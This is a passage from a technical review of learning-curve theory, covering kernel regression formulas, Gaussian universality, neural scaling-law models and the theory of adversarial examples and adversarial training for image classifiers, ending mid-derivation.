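The eigenfunctions φ_i are uncorrelated functions of the input with mean square 1, and the eigenvalues λ_i are their weights in the kernel. The target function is a sum of the same modes, f(x) = Σ v_i φ_i(x), and mode i contributes v_i² to its mean square.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the learning curve from the λ_i and v_i alone. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the result to noisy labels. In the notation of Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, the first step is to find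 the number κ that satisfies

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n,

where n is the number of examples and δ the ridge penalty. The ratio L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) is the learnability of mode i. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the fraction of v_i that the model recovers, on average over training sets. The mean squared error on new examples, including noise of variance σ² in their labels, is then

[ Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ² ] / [ 1 − (1/n) Σ L_i² ].

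By the first equation, the learnabilities add up to at most n, and modes with large eigenvalues have the largest shares. The denominator accounts for overfitting. It approaches zero when the model has almost fully learned n modes from n examples, which produces the double descent peak. With equal eigenvalues and no penalty, the formula reduces to the least-squares result of Hastie and colleagues, plus the noise in the new label.

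An example is a kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, followed by a million eigenvalues of 0.000001. There is no penalty and no noise, and the target has half its mean square in each of the first two modes.

| Examples | κ | Learnability of mode 1 | Learnability of mode 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

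With ten examples, the model has learned most of the first mode and almost nothing of the second, so the error is close to one half. The second mode's eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, so it needs about 100 times as many examples. Each of the million tiny modes has almost no learnability, but at n = 100 they together account for 98.5 of the 100 available units of learnability. Their combined effect is like a ridge penalty of 1, the self-induced regularisation Mei and Montanari described.

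Bordelon and colleagues derived the same formula in two ways, with the replica method and by tracking how one additional example changes the fit. Both derivations are approximate. Karkada and colleagues note that the formula is exact only in a limit where the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables and the number of modes at each eigenvalue grows with n. No realistic kernel meets these conditions, but the formula's errors in experiments are small even at modest n.

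### Tests on images

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST with the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Distinguishing zeros from ones takes fewer examples than distinguishing eights from nines, and the calculated curves reproduce this difference. It arises because the top modes contain more of the target for zeros and ones, which Canatar and colleagues call better task-model alignment. The eigenvalues are nearly the same for both tasks, so they cannot explain the difference.

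In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) proved a formula for a more general model, in which teacher and student may use different Gaussian features and the loss can be any convex function. To apply it to real images, they measured the covariance of the student's features and their correlation with the labels on the full dataset of 70,000 images. For ridge regression, the formula needs no other information about the teacher. The predicted errors matched experiments on telling odd from even digits in MNIST and upper-body from lower-body clothing in Fashion-MNIST, including the position of the peak. They deviated from the experiments when the training set approached the size of the full dataset. In the model, a student with enough data can recover the teacher exactly and reach zero error, whereas the error on real images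 stays above zero.

These tests use labels from far more images than the model trains on, so they explain a learning curve after the fact rather than forecast it. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) estimated the test error from the training set alone. In the kernel theory, the training error equals the test error multiplied by (δ/(nκ))², and the kernel matrix of the training inputs is enough to estimate κ. If κ is five times δ/n, for example, the test error should be 25 times the training error. This way of estimating test error is called generalised cross-validation and dates from the 1970s.

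Wei and colleagues applied it to the neural tangent kernels of ResNets, a standard type of image network, with 18 to 101 layers. They used five image datasets and took the weights either at random initialisation or after training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. They also tested an estimate based on the length of the weight vector, as in many worst-case bounds, but it rose as the training set grew, while the actual error fell.

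Karkada and colleagues went back to the pixels. Their method needs no kernel matrix, only the covariance matrix of the images and a decomposition of the target into polynomials. It rests on a guess about the modes: for common kernels that do not change when all inputs rotate together, the eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials in the principal components of the data. The eigenvalue of such a polynomial is

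λ = c_ℓ × (the product of the variances of the components in it),

where ℓ is the polynomial's degree and c_ℓ depends only on the kernel and the typical length of an input. A component that appears squared contributes its variance twice.

For a Gaussian kernel of width 2, c_ℓ is proportional to 1/4^ℓ. If two components have variances 0.5 and 0.1, their linear functions have eigenvalues 0.125 and 0.025, up to a common factor, and the quadratic function of the first has eigenvalue 0.016. The model therefore learns a quadratic function of the stronger component almost as early as a linear function of the weaker one.

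The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones on three collections of small colour images: CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images), SVHN (house numbers) and a reduced version of ImageNet. The targets included vehicles versus animals and prime versus composite digits. Predictions that treated the pixels as equally variable in all directions were far off. Decomposing the target still took 80,000 labelled images, although the result can be reused for other kernels. Some kernels also required rescaled images.

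The guess about the modes is less accurate for narrow kernels and, surprisingly, for simpler data. It was less accurate on MNIST than on natural images, and quantitatively wrong on a table of mushroom characteristics. The principal components of complex images are closer to Gaussian than those of simple data, probably because each combines many pixels that vary in many ways.

### When Gaussian formulas fail

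Theory that assumes Gaussian inputs can predict learning curves on photographs, even though photographs are not Gaussian. For ridge regression, Loureiro and colleagues point out that the errors depend on the inputs only through the covariance matrices of the training sample and of the distribution it is drawn from. In high dimension, the relevant combinations of these matrices take nearly the same values for a broad class of distributions. Gaussian inputs with the same covariance therefore give the same learning curve, an example of universality.

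Other losses depend on the full distribution of the model's score, the weighted sum w·x. If the sum has many small, weakly related terms, the score is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. High dimension supplies many terms, but a few of them can still dominate.

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate two claims that are often both called "universality". The first is that the error is the same as for Gaussian inputs with matching mean and covariance, and the second is that the score is Gaussian. For the square loss, mathematicians have proved the first claim in many settings, and it can hold even when the second is false. For other convex losses, recent proofs assume that the score is nearly Gaussian for all weight vectors in some set and that training ends inside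 this set. Training can violate the assumption by aligning the weights with a special direction in the data.

They describe the score on a new input as approximately

w·x ≈ m·x + s z,

where m is the average weight vector over training sets, z is an independent standard Gaussian variable and s is a constant. The random part of the weights spreads over many coordinates and gives the Gaussian term. The systematic part m keeps whatever shape the data have along it, so the score is Gaussian only if m·x is. This result depends on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian data. In a simulation with two-humped input coordinates, the Gaussian prediction was right for the square loss and failed once the loss included some absolute error.

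Low-dimensional structure is one cause of failure. If the signal lies in a few non-Gaussian directions and the rest of the input is Gaussian noise, m picks out those directions. A mixture of two clusters has the same effect, because a good classifier aligns with the line joining the clusters, so the distribution of its scores has two peaks.

Heavy tails cause a different problem, because a few training inputs with much larger norms than the others can dominate the fit. Averaging over many dimensions does not remove this effect, since the larger norm affects all coordinates of an input together.

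Loureiro and colleagues found that the Gaussian theory did not predict the learning curves of logistic regression on grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and other objects. It did predict them for similar images from a generative network when another network supplied the labels.

The formulas treat the features as fixed, so applying them to trained features also requires care. For Fashion-MNIST, Loureiro and colleagues trained a network, froze its features and refitted the output layer with the square loss. The theory predicted the squared error well at every stage of training, but not the fraction of wrong answers, which depends on more than the mean and covariance of the features. Training probably makes that fraction harder to predict by separating the classes into clusters.

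### Power laws from spectra

In large networks, the error often falls as a power of the amount of data. Kernel regression does the same if the target's mean squared coefficient in mode i falls as i^−(1+s) and the kernel's eigenvalues also follow a power law. With n examples, the model learns roughly the first n modes. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) approximates the error by summing the target's mean squared coefficients over the remaining modes. This sum is proportional to n^−s, and the approximation holds provided that s is not too large compared with the decay of the eigenvalues.

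Wei and colleagues estimated the decay rates from training data and compared the predicted exponent with the one they measured:

| Dataset and network | Features | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 0.181 | 0.162 |
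| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Random | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Pretrained | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Pretrained kernels scale better than random ones because more of the target lies in their top modes, even though their eigenvalues decay more slowly. This complicates the conclusion in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) that steeper spectra make additional data more valuable. The paper's exponent is 2s′/(2s′ + 1/β), where β is the decay rate of the spectrum and s′ measures how well the target fits the kernel. The exponent rises with β only if s′ stays fixed, but pretraining changes both.

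The same argument applies to model size. A model with N random features can represent only about N modes, which adds an error of order N^−s. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how Bahri and colleagues derived power laws in both dataset size and model size from a power-law kernel spectrum. On this account, the power laws in network performance come from power laws in the data, which still need an explanation.

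In the simplest version, the exponents for data and model size are equal. For language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.28 and 0.34 after subtracting an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. Kernel exponents on images are in a similar range to Kaplan's, but this is weak evidence for a common cause because the losses differ and the choice of what to subtract can triple the exponent.

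Results on tabular data give some support to the idea that the exponent depends mainly on the dataset. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted learning curves for nine methods on eight datasets. On seven of the datasets, a single exponent shared by all methods fitted almost as well as a separate one for each method. The listed exponents ranged from 0.006 for delivery times to 0.34 for a financial dataset. But the CIFAR-10 exponent in the table above nearly triples with pretraining, so the exponent can also depend strongly on the features.

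### How much data lazy models need

With an exponent of 0.059, the kernel with random features would need about 130,000 times as many images to halve its squared error on CIFAR-10. The kernel with pretrained features would need about 70 times as many.

Bordelon and colleagues' theory explains why kernels need so much data. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, there are about d^ℓ independent polynomials of degree ℓ, all with similar eigenvalues. The kernel therefore needs on the order of d^ℓ examples to learn them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a kernel would need about 9 million examples to learn quadratic functions alone. The training set contains 50,000, yet the best networks classify more than 99% of test images correctly.

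This estimate is too pessimistic for kernels on real images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. By one measure, Karkada and colleagues put the effective dimension of CIFAR-5m at only about 9. Even so, lazy models make more errors than networks that adapt their features. Wei and colleagues compared kernel regression on pretrained features with ordinary further training of the same network. The kernel misclassified 6.7% of CIFAR-10 images and the network 4.3%. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the error rates were 21.3% and 15.3%. The comparison is biased towards the kernel, because its features already come from training on ImageNet.

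Kernel theory also partly predicts how networks that learn features train. Karkada and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on single polynomials, using fresh examples at every step. Polynomials with larger kernel eigenvalues λ took less time to learn, but the training time scaled as λ^(−1/2), compared with λ^(−1) for lazy training. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller than another's therefore takes a feature-learning network 100 times as long to learn, compared with 10,000 times as long for a lazy network. They confirmed this scaling over a range of widths, depths and learning rates, but did not derive it.

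### Scaling laws with feature learning

Newer models obtain power laws without a fixed list of kernel modes. In the simplest model, a task consists of separate skills, and an example requires skill k with probability proportional to k^−(1+β). A learner masters a skill after seeing it about once. After D examples, it has learned the skills up to about k = D^(1/(1+β)). A new example requires one of the remaining skills with probability proportional to k^−β, so the error falls as D^(−β/(1+β)). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers independently found the same formula in studies of human debugging, assembly and repair work.

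This model assumes that skills are separate and does not explain how a network acquires them. Two models from 2026 describe how features are learned. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, the target combines hidden features whose strengths follow a power law, and the number of examples needed to detect a feature is inversely proportional to the square of its strength. The learner finds the strong features first, and the error comes from those it has not yet found. *Neural Quadratic Forms* finds a similar pattern during training: the network learns each feature suddenly, and many such steps add up to a smooth power law. In the wide networks of Barbier and colleagues, the most influential hidden units similarly specialise first.

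For language, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two measurements on text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The correlation between two tokens m places apart falls as m^−β. In a training set of P tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations are of order 1/√P, so the model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The second measurement is how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. With m previous tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to m^−γ. Inserting the largest usable distance gives

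excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The measured value of γ was about 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of stories written by language models, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, four times as much text would double the usable context, and the learning-curve exponents would be 0.16 and 0.13. With the measured values of β, the predictions closely matched the learning curves of small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch, especially those with long contexts.

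Cagnetta and colleagues fitted none of the formula's parameters to the learning curves, but they estimated γ from the losses of trained models because counting long contexts directly is infeasible. They also assume that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, so that its performance is limited mainly by how far back it can look. They expect this assumption to fail for kernels and shallow networks, which would need too many examples to learn functions of many tokens.

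## Adversarial examples in Gaussian clusters and concentric spheres

A classifier with a low generalisation error can still have a high robust error. In 2018, three groups published artificial data models simple enough that both errors can be calculated. Each model supports a different explanation of adversarial examples: too little training data, features that are informative but fragile, or the geometry of high-dimensional space. The calculations use only elementary probability, without the replica method.

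### Two Gaussian clusters

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two round clusters of points in d dimensions, one for each label. An input with label y = ±1 is

x = yθ + σg,

where g is standard Gaussian noise and θ is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner does not know. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, and the noise can be much larger, with σ of order d^(1/4). No single coordinate then reveals the label, but all of them together do.

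One training example is enough for a low ordinary error. The learner sets its weight vector to w = yx, the Hebb rule for a single example. On a new input, the score y w·x has mean d and standard deviation about σ²√d. For d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the mean lies 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so the error is 0.004%.

An attacker who may change every coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, the weights are mostly noise. They contribute little to the score on new inputs, but the attacker can exploit all of them. At ε = 0.25, a twentieth of the noise in each coordinate, the robust error is 53%. Averaging yx over three examples reduces the noise in the weights and lowers the robust error to 0.5%. With 100 million dimensions and σ = 50, one example still gives an ordinary error of 0.003%, but a robust error below 1% takes about 120 examples.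 This number increases as √d as d grows further.

A robust classifier exists, but the learner has too few examples to find θ accurately enough. With θ itself as the weight vector, the attack at ε = 0.25 removes only about a quarter of the mean score, and the robust error is practically zero.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other algorithm can avoid this need for more examples. For σ of order d^(1/4), the average robust error stays close to one half when the number of examples n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging succeeds once n exceeds another constant times ε²√d. For smaller ε, one example is enough.

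The proof draws the coordinates of θ from a standard Gaussian distribution. Let z be the average of yx over the training set. By Bayes' rule, the remaining uncertainty about θ is Gaussian, with centre

m = n z/(n + σ²).

To anyone who has only the training set, new inputs labelled +1 therefore form a cloud around m, and inputs labelled −1 form an identical cloud around −m. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from the +1 inputs and add it to the −1 inputs. Both clouds are then centred at zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. A typical coordinate of m has size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. Since σ² is of order √d, the largest coordinate stays below ε until n reaches the order of ε²√d/log d.

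In the example with 100 million dimensions, every algorithm trained on four examples has an average robust error of at least 48% by this argument. The argument does not settle what happens between four and 120 examples. The attacker needs to know the training set but not the classifier, so the same perturbation works against every classifier trained on those data. This resembles the transfer of adversarial examples between real networks, where a perturbation designed for one network often causes another to make errors.

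The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of noise. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But replacing each coordinate of an attacked input with its sign undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. A similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed for robustness on MNIST, where the images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

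Schmidt and colleagues say the lower bound might not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than in the model, or if an algorithm has built-in knowledge that suits real images but would fail for most other choices of θ.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In the Gaussian clusters, more data eventually makes both ordinary and robust error low. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a data distribution for which this is impossible even with unlimited data. They had noticed that adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy when examples are scarce but lowers it when the training set is large. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a later proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models.

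In the model, the first feature of an input equals the label y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these d features is almost useless for predicting y, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of this average therefore gives the wrong label for only 0.13% of inputs, compared with 5% for the first feature.

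Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε against the label. At ε = 0.03, the size of the weak features' mean, the attack can make their average uninformative about the label. At ε = 0.06, it can shift the mean of that average to −0.03y, the value for the other class without an attack, and a classifier that uses only the weak features is then wrong on 99.87% of inputs. The same attack reduces the reliable feature's magnitude from 1 to no less than 0.94, so its sign still matches the label for 95% of inputs.

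No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, most inputs labelled +1 have a reliable feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. Unaltered inputs labelled −1 show the same combination in the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong. A classifier with an ordinary error of 1% can answer +1 on at most a fifth of these unaltered inputs. It therefore also answers +1 on at most a fifth of the attacked ones, and its robust error is at least 81%. In general, an ordinary error of δ implies a robust error of at least

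1 − δp/(1−p).

A classifier with an ordinary error of 4% has a robust error of at least 24%. The classifier that uses only the reliable feature has an ordinary and robust error of 5%. Adversarial training produces this classifier, while standard training produces one that depends on the weak features.

### Well-separated classes

The conflict arises because the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved the inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that the conflict disappears if inputs from different classes always lie at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class whose region is nearest. An input from one class is at distance zero from its own region and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the original class is still at least as near as any other.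 Ordinary and robust error are then both zero, except for possible ties when the perturbation has size exactly r.

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, every test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.22 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and attacks typically change pixels by at most 0.031. The smallest difference in SVHN is 0.11. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, the classes in all four datasets are separated by more than twice the usual attack size. They concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from the training methods and is not inherent in the data.

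The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence for its premise. In high dimension, a finite sample from two overlapping classes also looks well separated. Among 50,000 inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers above, the closest pair with different labels would differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the attack size. Yet the trade-off provably exists in that model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern samples and do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

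Even when a robust classifier exists, an algorithm may not be able to learn it from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks to make this point. Every task has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy, because the sign of one coordinate gives the label.

Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the objection that humans seem both accurate and robust. They replied that humans are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that humans ignore. They also argued that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may rely on such features for their accuracy and become less accurate when adversarial training removes them.

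### Do networks use fragile features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if this average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation of each input. In the example with 10,000 weak features, an attack of size 0.06 lowers the usefulness of the reliable feature from 0.90 to 0.84, and that of the average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95. Standard training does not favour the reliable feature, because it rewards only usefulness on unaltered inputs.

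In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose one of the ten classes at random for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. An image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to any person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

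The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The labels had almost no connection with what people see in the training images, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

Robust features might explain part of the result, because a perturbation towards "cat" could also strengthen robust cat features slightly. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage can account for a small amount of the test accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely avoids the problem by relabelling each class as a fixed other class, so that, for example, all dogs are labelled as cats. A network that relied on the visible content would then call dogs in the test set cats and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7%.

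Ilyas and colleagues also altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness, so changing the data can provide some of the protection that normally requires adversarial training.

These experiments show that fragile, predictive features exist and that networks use them, but not that every adversarial example comes from them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist but argue that fragile features alone are enough to keep standard networks vulnerable.

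### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found adversarial examples in a task with no overlap between classes, practically unlimited data and, by design, no fragile features. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The network has to tell which sphere an input comes from, so the correct answer depends only on the input's length.

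They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million examples. It made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point on the inner sphere and moving along the sphere in the direction that increased the loss. This attack is consistent because the length of the input never changes. The search reached an error at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

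A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close to typical inputs. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in d dimensions. However these errors are arranged, the average distance from a random point to the nearest one is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1% and d = 500, the limit is 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

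The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which states that errors are furthest from typical points when they form a round cap at one pole. On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. Almost the whole sphere therefore lies close to the equator, and a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.10. This is an example of concentration of measure, in which every set with a non-negligible share of the space lies close to almost all points.

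Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three types and found that the networks' errors were nearly as far from typical points as the theorem allows. On the spheres, such a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors. Raising the distance limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is learnable here. A simpler network that squares the output of each hidden unit has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary,

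Σ a_i z_i² = 1,

where the z_i are the input's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. It is perfect if all 500 coefficients a_i lie between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million examples, training found such a solution. With one million, it again produced no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 coefficients were outside the range. For a random point, the deviations largely cancel in the sum. An attacker can instead move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong.

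A nearest-neighbour classifier has a different weakness on the same data. It misclassifies points on the outer sphere because they are only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere, but about 1.84 from another random point on the outer sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) obtains a robust classifier by linking all points closer than a threshold slightly above √2, which connects all the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated. Schmidt and colleagues likewise suspect that the difficulty in the experiment came from the type of network and not from a lack of information in the data.

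### Are images concentrated like spheres?

The sphere is an extreme case because it varies equally in all directions. If the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation s in their most variable direction, a classifier's errors can all lie at the far end of that direction. With an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs are then more than 2.33s from the nearest error. Images vary far more in a few directions than in the rest, so s is large and errors can be far from typical inputs.

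Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical image. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of images, and its errors were at an average distance of only 1.3. Concentration of measure would have allowed a much larger distance, so it does not explain this network's vulnerability.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to estimate the limit from a sample of images by searching for the region that holds a given share of the images and has the fewest other images within reach of an attack. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using regions with a flat border, which are optimal for some Gaussian distributions. For CIFAR-10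 and pixel changes of up to 8/255, they found that concentration still permits a robust error below 7%. The earlier method gave about 18%.

Concentration therefore cannot be the main reason image networks are vulnerable. But the estimate ignores the labels, and Prescott and colleagues did not produce a classifier that reaches this limit. A sensible classifier might not make its errors in a region with few neighbours. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that realistic limits must account for the labels.

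*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if most of at least one class occupies a very small part of the input space. Natural images probably satisfy this condition, since most arrays of pixels look like noise. The theorem may seem to conflict with the previous one because the paper calls such a class "concentrated", but it uses the word in a different sense.

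Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, applied the geometric argument to the regions that a network assigns to each class, rather than to the data. Starting from random noise, they sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 network classified with over 90% confidence. By a covariance-based measure, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. In a solvable model where the region is an ellipsoid, the mean squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full.

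This gives a reason why some region of the wrong class should be near any image, but the model's distances are larger than those of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by 1.7. The model also takes the region's dimension as given, so it does not explain why training produces such large regions.

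## A linear classifier trained against attack

Theorists have calculated exactly, in the proportional limit, the robust error that adversarial training of a linear classifier reaches with a given number of examples. They did this by adding an attacker to the teacher–student perceptron. The data models of 2018 show when a robust classifier exists and, in some cases, how many examples a learner needs to find one, but they do not give this error.

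### The worst perturbation in closed form

A linear classifier with weight vector w gives an input x the score w·x/√d, and an example with label y has margin y w·x/√d. The most harmful ℓ2 attack of size ε shifts x in the direction of −yw. This lowers every margin by ε‖w‖/√d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

An attack reduces the margin by an amount proportional to ‖w‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. This dual norm is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ of size 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, so under an ℓ∞ limit the margin falls by ε Σ|w_i|/√d.

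If the loss g decreases with the margin, the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Adversarial training against attacks of size ε_t therefore minimises

Σ g( y_i w·x_i/√d − ε_t ‖w‖*/√d ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the last term is an ordinary ridge penalty. If g is convex, the whole expression is convex in w, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For ℓ2 attacks, requiring every reduced margin to be positive amounts to Gardner's storage condition with κ = ε_t.

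Adel Javanmard, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Hamed Hassani studied the trade-off between ordinary and robust error for regression in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020). Hossein Taheri, Ramtin Pedarsani and Christos Thrampoulidis studied classification in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020), with labels from either a linear teacher or a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Tanner and colleagues then allowed features to differ in how informative they are about the label and how easily an attacker can change them.

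### The block feature model

In the model of Tanner and colleagues, the inputs are Gaussian and their coordinates fall into blocks. All coordinates in a block have the same variance ω, the same typical size of teacher weight, an attack weight v and a defence weight ζ. The attacker may use any perturbation with

Σ δ_i²/v_i ≤ ε²,

and can therefore move coordinates with a large v further. The defence weights limit the perturbations during training in the same way, with ε_t in place of ε. The defender can thus prepare for a different attack from the one that comes. Features with a small variance relative to their attack weight are fragile, because a permitted perturbation is large compared with their natural variation.

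Four order parameters describe the trained student:

- m is the covariance between the student's score and the teacher's.
- q is the variance of the student's score.
- P is the average of ζ_i w_i² over all coordinates.
- A is the average of v_i w_i² over all coordinates.

The attack during training lowers every margin by ε_t√P, and the attack on new inputs lowers it by ε√A.

Adversarial training is harder to analyse than ordinary training because the margin reduction depends on the weights, which change during training. Tanner and colleagues treat P as a separate variable and use a multiplier P̂ to enforce its definition. For a given P, the problem becomes ordinary training with a shifted loss and an additional penalty. To prove their result, they construct a message-passing algorithm whose fixed point minimises the training loss, and track it with state evolution. They also derive the result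 with the replica method.

The calculation ends in eight equations for m, q, P, a response parameter V and four partners, m̂, q̂, P̂ and V̂. Four of the equations describe the examples. Each example pulls the student's score towards a lower loss and away from the value that the other examples favour, and averages over these pulls give the four partners. The other four equations describe the weights. In a direction with variance ω, defence weight ζ and teacher weight w⋆, the student's weight behaves, up to a rescaling of m̂, like

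(m̂ω w⋆ + √(q̂ω) z) / (λ + V̂ω + P̂ζ),

where z is a standard Gaussian number that represents the randomness of the training set. Averages over all directions then give m, q, P and A.

Adversarial training makes P̂ nonzero, so P̂ζ acts as an extra ridge penalty. Even if ζ is the same for every feature, this penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance features most, because V̂ω is small for them.

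Tanner and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of logistic regression on inputs with 1,000 coordinates, averaged over 20 runs. The predicted and simulated errors agreed closely. The attack size was ε = 0.2, less than 1% of the length of a typical input.

### Generalisation error and boundary error

The order parameters determine both parts of the robust error, the generalisation error and the boundary error. The generalisation error is θ/π, where

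cos θ = m/√((ρ + τ²)q),

ρ is the variance of the teacher's score and τ² that of the label noise. Let t be the absolute value of the student's score divided by its standard deviation √q. The attacker can flip the answer if t is below

k = ε√(A/q).

With Ψ and Dt as in Gardner's calculation, the student is right about an input at t with probability Ψ(−t/tan θ), so

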